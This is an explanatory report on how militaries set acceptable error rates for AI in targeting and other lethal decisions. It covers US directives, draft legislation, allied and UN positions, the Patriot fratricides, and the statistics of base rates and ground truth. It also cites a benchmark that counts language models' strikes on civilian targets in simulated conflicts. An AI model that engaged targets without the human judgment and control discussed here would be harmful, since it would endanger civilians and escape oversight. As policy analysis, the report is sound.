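# Setting acceptable error rates for AI in lethal and safety-critical military decisions

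## What an acceptable error rate means in military use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect and classify objects, to recommend targets and, in some weapons, to attack without a further order from a person. All of these systems make some errors. An acceptable error rate is the share of wrong decisions that a military will tolerate before it refuses to field a system, restricts it or takes it out of service. The idea comes from safety engineering and is hard to apply to targeting, because weapons are meant to do harm and people disagree about which harm counts as a mistake.

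Whether an army may use a drone that misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred depends on what those terms mean. Mistaking a bus for a tank can kill the passengers, mistaking a tank for a bus lets the tank escape, and confusing two models of enemy tank may not matter. "In a hundred" could refer to the vehicles that pass under the camera, those the software labels hostile or those the drone attacks, and these rates can differ enormously. "Use" could mean sending the drone to attack alone or letting it suggest targets to an officer who has time to check them. Location also matters, because targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). An error rate measured on a desert test range may therefore not hold in a town.

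An error rate is the share of decisions of a stated kind that are wrong under stated conditions. For a drone, a usable error rate might be that 1% of the vehicles it attacked in daylight trials over open ground, without jamming, were not military vehicles. A system's operating conditions are the places, targets, weather, countermeasures and tempo for which a military has tested and approved it, and the measured error rate is only a guess outside them.

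### Four kinds of system

The consequences of a wrong identification depend heavily on who picks the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive behind the most commonly cited definitions, classifies weapons on that basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the technology's sophistication has little bearing on the classification. Other governments have adopted similar wording, but according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is still no universally accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

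Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. Its operator chooses the area and the type of target, and the drone selects the particular radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US definition.

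An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that its operator can watch and stop. One example is Phalanx, the gun US Navy ships use to shoot down incoming missiles, though it is unclear how much the supervision helps. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, lists Phalanx among weapons that a person may oversee but can hardly keep pace with. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive passenger only the illusion of control at highway speed in dense traffic.

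A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. One example is HARM, an American missile that homes on radar emissions. Scharre compares it with Harpy because the two could use the same sensor and targeting algorithm, yet HARM would still be semi-autonomous and Harpy autonomous. The distinction is less clear when the operator selects a group. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a group but rules out a general class, such as every tank of one model. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If a drone then hits a tank from another unit, one official might record a success and another an error.

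Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. A well-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines imagery with other intelligence and marks possible targets for analysts and commanders. The directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so much of this software probably falls outside it, even though a bad recommendation can also lead to deaths.

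How much control an operator has over a weapon depends on its use as well as its design. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene while the drone carries out the whole mission. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. An error rate measured with an operator deciding on each target does not apply when the operator only supervises, or vice versa.

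An error rate doesn't show how much damage a failure could do. A person who must approve each attack can halt a failing weapon after one bad strike, whereas an autonomous weapon could in the worst case keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Identical weapons are also likely to share the same software flaw, so Scharre urges militaries to consider the damage that all weapons of a type could do if they failed together. An error rate of one in a hundred could mean occasional isolated errors, or a fleet that works for 99 days and fails everywhere on the hundredth.

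### Where errors enter

American forces divide an attack on a newly found target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), and mistakes can occur at any of them. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial military reference, lists the steps in order, and the U.S. Army devotes an appendix of its targeting manual to them.

Finding means noticing that something may be a target. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. Fixing means establishing where the object is and, on some accounts, what it is. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine,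 Italy placed positive identification in this step for targets that forces find and attack on the move. Improving the original identification will not prevent a later tracking error, in which the system loses the right vehicle behind a building and picks up the wrong one.

At the target step, people or software match a weapon to the object, check the restrictions and seek approval. Decision-support software has done most of its work by then, and its mistakes affect the strike only if a person fails to stop them. Engagement adds physical errors, such as a missile that misses and hits a house. At the assessment step, a false report of failure can prompt a second strike, while a false report of success leaves an error out of the records used to calculate the next error rate.

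### False and missed engagements

A false engagement is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, or not the intended one. A missed engagement is a failure to attack or intercept a real target or threat. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. That definition does not clearly cover one common kind of mistake. If an officer orders a strike on a warehouse, mistakenly believing it is a barracks, the strike is a false engagement even though the officer intended to hit that building.

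With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. An air-defence crew that fires at every unidentified track will let few missiles through but will eventually kill a friendly pilot. Waiting for certainty avoids that but may lose the base. The Department of Defense acknowledges this tradeoff by defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as never engaging.

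In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), automotive safety engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, distinguish three kinds of harm: the harm a defence system causes unintentionally, the harm it causes on purpose, and the harm an enemy does if nothing stops the attack. Most false engagements fall under the first kind, and missed engagements fall under the third. Unintended harm can also occur without any error. In their example of a ground-based air-defence missile, debris from a perfect interception can still fall on people. Braun and colleagues concede that the harm from an enemy is extremely hard to calculate because it depends on predictions of what an adversary will do. The evidence is therefore weaker for missed engagements than for false ones, since investigators can sometimes count the deaths from a false engagement but often have only a forecast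 of the harm from holding fire.

Sometimes the trade is between lives and equipment rather than between one set of lives and another. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a 2019 report for the Center for Naval Analyses in which Larry Lewis proposed shifting risk onto the machine. An uncrewed vehicle can wait, or move closer for a better look, when a frightened crew would shoot. The military loses more vehicles but attacks fewer people by mistake. This option is much less useful to a crew with a missile seconds away.

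### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Officials often use these three words interchangeably. For an identification system, accuracy is how often its answers are right. In gunnery, the word instead means how close a round lands to its aim point. A high accuracy score can mislead. On a road where 99 in 100 vehicles are civilian, software that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 99 percent and miss every tank. A system's confidence in its own answers is no better guide. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified static and wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

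IEEE distinguishes reliability, which is whether a system performs its intended function, from safety, which is whether it causes unintended harm. It notes that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes a stronger claim by the engineer Nancy Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Software that follows its instructions will consistently cause harm if those instructions are wrong or were written for a different war. For example, a radar-hunting weapon that never malfunctions will strike every emitter matching its library, including a captured radar that friendly troops have just switched on.

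The Patriot air-defence system is the best-known case from combat. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an incoming anti-radiation missile. Both of the jet's crew died. Brookings recounts the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which blamed causes including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the autonomous operation of the batteries and the absence of a friend-or-foe signal from the aircraft. Some of that was breakdown, and much of it was the system operating as its designers and commanders had arranged, under an assumption that no longer held. The Army had deployed the batteries to face heavy missile attack, but the sky filled with allied planes instead. In a separate incident, a Patriot operator approved the system's recommendation to fire on a supposed ballistic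 missile without independently checking it. The target was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot died.

The Army later addressed the problem by limiting when crews could use the automated functions, which it kept in place. Its air-defence manual now requires crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while engagements of ballistic and anti-radiation missiles are still typically automatic.

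A weapon can also be unreliable yet safe in the narrow engineering sense. An interceptor that fails to launch drops no debris and hits no friendly aircraft, but it leaves the people it was meant to protect exposed to attack. An error limit for a defensive weapon therefore needs a figure for missed engagements as well as false ones.

Errors in AI or automation can also kill when the system does not control a weapon. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false; a different judgment might have influenced a decision about using nuclear weapons. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not caught the problem, and Scharre describes the result as a near-catastrophic loss of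 the aircraft. Systems for identifying friendly forces can also do harm when they fail to transmit, as happened with the Tornado.

### Who sets the limit

As far as the public record shows, no military has published a single general error rate for AI targeting. Instead, several people set limits at different points in a weapon's life cycle. The United States divides this work roughly as follows.

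| Stage | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services and the under secretary for research and engineering | The performance the weapon must reach, and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for its autonomy |
| Safety | Safety boards, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and the procuring authority | Which hazards need a remedy, and how much remaining risk to accept |
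| Testing | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the services' own testers | What evidence is enough, and whether the weapon met the standard in realistic conditions |
| Legal review | Military and Defense Department lawyers | Whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war and other applicable law |
| Use | The commander | Where, when and against what to use the weapon, within its approval |

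The official who writes the requirement has the most direct control over the acceptable error rate, because testers measure against that requirement. If the official requires only that a weapon be "reliable", the tester ends up choosing the limit. The Department of Defense makes a named under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds, but its directive gives no figures. The commander decides last and can only add restrictions, such as forbidding a weapon's use near a town even if it passed every test. Commanders may not extend a weapon's approval to a new kind of target.

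The officials and organizations involved are changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials were working to make the plan more definite.

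Who should set acceptable error rates is disputed. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have begun to decide how much risk to tolerate from AI because governments have not agreed on a level. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered quantitative risk analysis. Starr believed that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West also argue that safety has meaning only for a specific use, which counts against a single acceptable error rate for all targeting.

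Braun and colleagues add that a limit that looks right at the design stage may be wrong by the time the weapon is used. Weapons can take decades to develop, and a public that would barely tolerate the risk of an accidental missile launch in peacetime might judge the same risk quite differently under attack. Braun and colleagues favour openness about how officials balance the risks, but not full disclosure, which could help an attacker. That concern is a fair reason to keep a particular weapon's figures secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the public from knowing how officials arrive at them.

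## What the rules require and what human judgment means in them

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous weapons, is also the main American policy on their errors. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies to anyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Several of its clauses relate to error, but none specifies a numerical error rate.

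### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The best-known clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate" or "judgment." The clause also requires only that the weapon allow this judgment, not that a person exercise it each time the weapon fires. A commander who sends a drone to hunt radars over a stretch of sea for an hour could satisfy the clause without seeing any of the targets.

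Some related clauses are easier to check. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, show the weapon's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. A tester can time how long an operator takes to shut a weapon down, but the directive sets no time limit. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", without saying how much damage is unacceptable.

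The directive requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure covers human error, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, as well as malfunctions and bad code. A drone fooled by a decoy has therefore failed, even if its software ran as written. If a contractor leaves jammed trials out of an error rate, the rate doesn't cover every kind of failure in the directive's definition.

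For weapons that use AI, testers must also verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and that programmers can quickly adapt it to new data. The robustness check is only as demanding as those requirements, so if they cover only clear weather, a drone that mistakes buses for tanks in fog can still pass it.

The directive requires the tests, together with training and doctrine, to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated, keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and be robust enough to minimize failures. It doesn't specify the confidence level or maximum error rate a statistician would expect, such as 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attack in a hundred is a false engagement.

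The clause on minimizing failures covers both their probability and their consequences, so designers can comply partly by limiting the damage each error does. They might give a drone a smaller warhead, or make it shut down after 20 minutes, without making it better at recognizing tanks. The directive also requires senior officials to check, before development begins, that the planned testing is "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement." A weapon that could hit a crowded market should therefore face harder tests than one that could only hit an empty boat, but officials have no scale for how much harder.

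The directive comes closest to setting a numerical limit when it refers to "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability." This phrase appears in a paragraph on research priorities, not in the list of checks that officials make before approving a weapon. The under secretary who oversees those priorities must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon except its AI. For the AI, the under secretary must help write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles. One of those principles is that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life.

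The policy regulates how the department approves weapons. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. A high error rate doesn't violate any clause by itself. A weapon falls short of the policy only if an official judges the evidence insufficient or the risk unacceptable.

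There is a little evidence of how officials treat such standards. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

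Ten projects are too few to generalize from, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo that has less force than the directive, which does require monitoring of autonomous weapons. But the office that helps teach officials about the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, so a project team has few people to ask what "reliable" should mean for its system.

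### The 2026 order to update the directive

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across defence and intelligence. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and the deadline passed on 3 September. News coverage since then does not seem to mention a new text. One may exist, but the 2023 version remains the best available guide to the rule.

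NSPM-11 defines several terms that the directive leaves undefined. Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions." Robustness is its ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

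Each definition leaves the standard for someone else to set. A drone that identifies trucks correctly 80 percent of the time could count as reliable if the military requires only 80 percent. The definition of robustness usefully covers conditions for which nobody approved the weapon, but a weapon could meet it with a low level of performance in those conditions. Corrective action still counts if an operator takes it only after the weapon's first wrong strike.

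The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The order to update the directive refers instead to AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The department could therefore keep or drop the old phrase, unless Congress writes it into law.

Figures could come from a different part of NSPM-11, which gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national-security AI. The public may never see these methods, since the memorandum allows for classification and calls for publication only "where appropriate."

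The update has also revived debate over what the directive should cover. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, connects that debate with the Pentagon's push to use AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the directive should cover the targeting software it probably exempts. According to the paper, software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the clauses on realistic testing and sufficient confidence would apply to the software as well as to the drone or missile that carries out the attack.

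### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress sets much of American defence policy through an annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft would ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This would write the directive's central phrase into law, so a defence secretary could not remove it alone.

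The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also describes some of what human judgment requires under the draft. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They would also need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Still, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The article describes only one categorical ban on a type of decision, which covers decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

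The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions, a requirement taken almost word for word from the directive. But the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the year. The legal duty to test realistically would be much less effective if the office had too few people to carry it out.

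The provisions were not yet law in mid-October. The committee had sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Four months later, the House had passed its own version, but the Senate's was still the committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text and send it to the president.

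The committee took substantial portions of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive's definition uses "select and engage". Changing "and" to "or" could cover many more weapons, including HARM, a missile that engages a radar by itself after an operator has selected that radar.

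Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility." A commander can be responsible for an attack without having judged it beforehand, so this wording might establish who is accountable for a false engagement without making one less likely.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

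British policy uses a similarly open phrase. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns its ethical principles into duties for project teams. One principle is that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable and robust, which again leaves the rate to whoever writes each system's requirements.

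JSP 936 differs from the American directive mainly in scope. It covers AI across British defence, not only in weapons, so it applies to targeting software that merely makes recommendations. It also requires organizations within the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for their AI, so at least one person's job includes asking where a project team's proposed error rate came from.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, which closely resembles the American version, applications should have well-defined uses, and developers should test each application for those uses throughout its life. The principles are commitments among allies rather than a standard for approving weapons, and members still certify most weapons under national procedures. Two allies could therefore follow the same principle and accept very different error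 rates, even for drones operating over the same town.

Australia has described human control as accumulating over a weapon's life. In a 2019 paper for UN talks, it set out a "system of control" that starts with law and design, continues through testing, training and the decision to use the weapon, and ends with a review after use. This approach usefully includes people who can prevent errors long before an attack. But it makes it harder to say that control was missing, because a weak check at one stage can look acceptable if officials assume another stage will make up for it.

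### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. At the end of 2025, the working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combined the British and American terms and added "control", a word the United States had long resisted.

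Many states want "meaningful human control", a term that the British campaign group Article 36 popularized from 2013. Austria and many Latin American countries want it in a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Russia argues that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred non-binding commitments and voted against a follow-up resolution in late 2025.

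"Meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate". In a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that meaningful control involves informed, conscious decisions and enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also included proper testing of the weapon and proper training of its operators. Much of this is consistent with the American directive. The two camps differ more over whether a treaty should make such conditions binding, and over how closely a person must be involved in each attack.

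In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. A commander can write most of those limits into an order as minutes, square kilometres and a maximum number of attacks.

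### When a person exercises judgment

Most of these policies don't specify when someone has to exercise judgment. A person can do so while designing a weapon, when sending it into an area, or at each attack, and needs different things in each case.

Designers and the officials who approve their work decide in advance what the weapon will treat as a target. They need to know what its sensors can tell apart, how often its software is wrong in each set of conditions, and how an enemy might fool it. Learning this usually takes months or years of trials. Since they won't be there when the weapon fires, they have to build in ways to stop it, such as a timer, a geographic boundary or a rule against firing when identification is uncertain. They also need the authority to refuse approval and withdraw bad software.

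Designers can't know what will be in front of the weapon on a particular day, so finding out is largely the job of the commander who deploys it. The commander needs to know what else is in the area, what is likely to enter it while the weapon is active, and how the weapon performs in those surroundings.

Suppose a drone attacks 90 percent of the tanks it sees and 1 percent of the civilian vehicles. Over a front line with 50 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 45 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about one attack in 450 would be a false engagement. Over a road with two tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would on average attack 1.8 tanks and five civilian vehicles, so nearly three attacks in four would be false. Because the drone's error rates are the same in both places, a commander who knew only its 1 percent error rate for civilian vehicles could make a terrible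 decision.

The commander may need minutes or hours to check the intelligence, and must then send the drone before the information goes out of date. At this stage, the commander can refuse to launch, narrow the area, shorten the mission or recall the weapon. If the drone cannot receive a recall order, the commander has to judge the whole mission before launch, including whether a bus might arrive half an hour later.

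For each attack, an operator needs to know what the object is, what evidence the software used and who else is nearby. The time available to check this depends on the workload. If software sends one operator 60 recommendations an hour, the operator has at most a minute for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can check only 20 of them, and the other 40 must wait or go ahead without much judgment. The operator must be free to reject a recommendation without a superior's permission. The default also matters, because a weapon that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas one that requires approval will not.

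An operator who only supervises a weapon has to notice an error, decide to intervene and get a command to the weapon. The number of attacks the weapon makes in that time is roughly its rate of attack multiplied by the time the operator takes. If a faulty weapon attacks every 20 seconds and the operator needs a minute to stop it, it will make about three more attacks. An official could use this calculation to turn "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" into a limit on how many seconds the operator can take. Against incoming missiles there may be no time to intervene, so the crew of a gun like Phalanx has to make most of its judgments when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode.

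### Whether "appropriate" can be tested

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued for a flexible standard because the appropriate level of human judgment varies between weapons, missions and environments, and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, approving its recommendations by reflex. Close human control doesn't necessarily reduce errors, since a self-guided missile may hit its intended target more often than one steered by a frightened person.

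Critics object that "appropriate" human judgment is so vague a standard that a weapon can hardly fail it. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. One official might consider 10 seconds per target appropriate for a drone swarm while another might insist on 10 minutes, and neither would have broken the rule. Lawyers also work with vague words, such as "reasonable" in negligence cases, but courts publish decisions that gradually show what the word means. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its reviews of autonomous weapons.

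The American argument is strong against a single figure for all weapons but much weaker against a separate figure for each weapon. Officials already approve a weapon for particular targets and environments. In the same document, they could state how many seconds an operator needs for each decision, how large an area the weapon may search, and how many false engagements per hundred attacks they will accept. But a crew required to spend 60 seconds on each target could leave the picture on the screen for that long without studying it, so testers would also need to check whether the crew was catching errors.

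In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment." He may be right for some systems, such as a defensive weapon that troops under missile attack badly need. But the argument depends on how imperfect the system is, which someone has to measure.

The committee based most of its text on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which tries to make the standard more definite by sorting weapons by risk. Under the bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), a weapon would be Level 1 if its failure posed little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk was moderate to high. Two officials could probably agree on the level of most weapons, but almost every drone with an explosive warhead would be Level 2, whether it attacked the wrong target once in ten attacks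 or once in ten thousand.

The records the committee wants systems to keep might be more useful. Auditors could take a random sample of recorded target choices, compare them with what later investigation found, and count the mistakes. The committee also proposes a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Ten false engagements in that repository could be out of 50 attacks or 50,000, so the military would also have to record how often its units used each system and under what conditions.

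## Deciding which errors to count and how to weigh them

An official who sets an error limit has to decide what to divide the errors by, how to establish that something was an error, which conditions the figure covers, and whether worse errors count for more. These choices can make the same weapon's error rate alarming or negligible.

### What to divide by

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory review, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, noted that allied aircraft made 41,000 flights during the same 30 days and that about 60 American and allied batteries were deployed. If every battery could have observed every flight, there were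 about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

| Two false engagements divided by | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American batteries | 11 | 18% |
| Allied flights | 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Possible observations of allied aircraft | About 2.5 million | 0.00008% |
| Days of combat | 30 | One every 15 days |

A pilot crossing the battery's airspace cares most about the rate of false engagements per flight, while an operator deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire cares most about the rate per engagement. Patriot would have met a limit of one false engagement per 10,000 flights but failed a limit of one per 10 engagements. The Army's air-defence commander at the time used the rate per engagement and considered 18 percent unacceptable.

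Neither rate shows how much harm a campaign will do, because that also depends on the number of attacks. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI tool called the Gospel then produced 100 a day. If 5 percent of the analysts' targets were wrong, they would have made two or three errors a year, while a tool that was wrong 1 percent of the time would make one a day.

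*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests the military decisions of language models in simulated conflicts. It measures errors over a whole campaign, reporting the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation. This captures the total harm, but a model that makes 200 careful attacks could score worse than one that makes 10 reckless ones. A limit for a campaign therefore needs both a rate per attack and a total.

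### Base rates

Patriot's rates differ so much largely because very few of the objects in the sky were enemy missiles. The share of real targets among all the objects a system examines is called the base rate. When it is low, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about many of the objects it flags.

Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military targets, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the targets and 99 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but it also flags 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Half of its flags are wrong, even though it classified 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly.

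*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule, to surveillance systems. If b is the base rate, s is the share of real targets that the software flags, and f is the share of other objects that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In the example, b is 0.01, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so half of the software's flags are wrong. If half the vehicles were targets, only 1 percent of its flags would be wrong. To match that rate with 100 targets in 10,000 vehicles, it could wrongly flag only one of the 9,900 non-targets, so f would have to be about a hundred times lower.

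Trained professionals often mistake a test's detection rate for the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a mammogram that detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have it, yet physicians asked for this figure have answered 80 percent.

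Testers can make the same mistake if they fill a test range with targets and then apply the result to a town. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates the effect for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. About 47 percent of its predictions of violence would be right in a group where 17.3 percent of people reoffend violently, but only 8 percent would be right in a group where 2 percent do.

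Leaked slides from the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The agency's software had a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, which would mean about 99,000 wrong flags, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* More training data cut the rate to 0.008 percent, which would still mean about 4,400 wrong flags. But a flag did not necessarily lead to a strike, and SC Magazine doubted that the algorithm was really killing thousands of innocent people.

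### What counts as the right answer

To count errors, testers need a set of answers they treat as correct, known as the ground truth. The NSA had seven known courier phones. It repeatedly hid one, trained the software on the other six and checked whether the software could find the hidden one. It also assumed that randomly chosen Pakistani phones did not belong to couriers. With only seven known courier phones, one more miss would raise the miss rate by about 14 percentage points.

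Ground truth is easy to establish on a test range because the testers placed the targets themselves. It is much harder to establish for a person who may belong to an armed group but wears no uniform, or for a building whose use has changed since the last satellite image. Testers also have to assess more than object recognition, because correctly identifying a truck does not establish that it is a lawful target.

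In combat, it may even be unclear who made the error. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter jet may have fired the missiles. The incident belongs in the record of either a ground-based system or a fighter and its pilot, depending on which account is right. Whoever keeps the record would also have to decide whether to count one error or three.

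### Conditions and severity

In 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental program for recognizing missiles. It performed well on images of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. On images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An average of the two results would not have shown how accurate the program was on either kind of image.

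The same problem affects fielded systems. Maven, the American targeting software, identified about 60 percent of objects correctly overall but fewer than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. The overall figure therefore depends on how much bad weather the testers included. If software is right 70 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in fog, it will score 60 percent when a quarter of the trials are foggy and 50 percent when half are.

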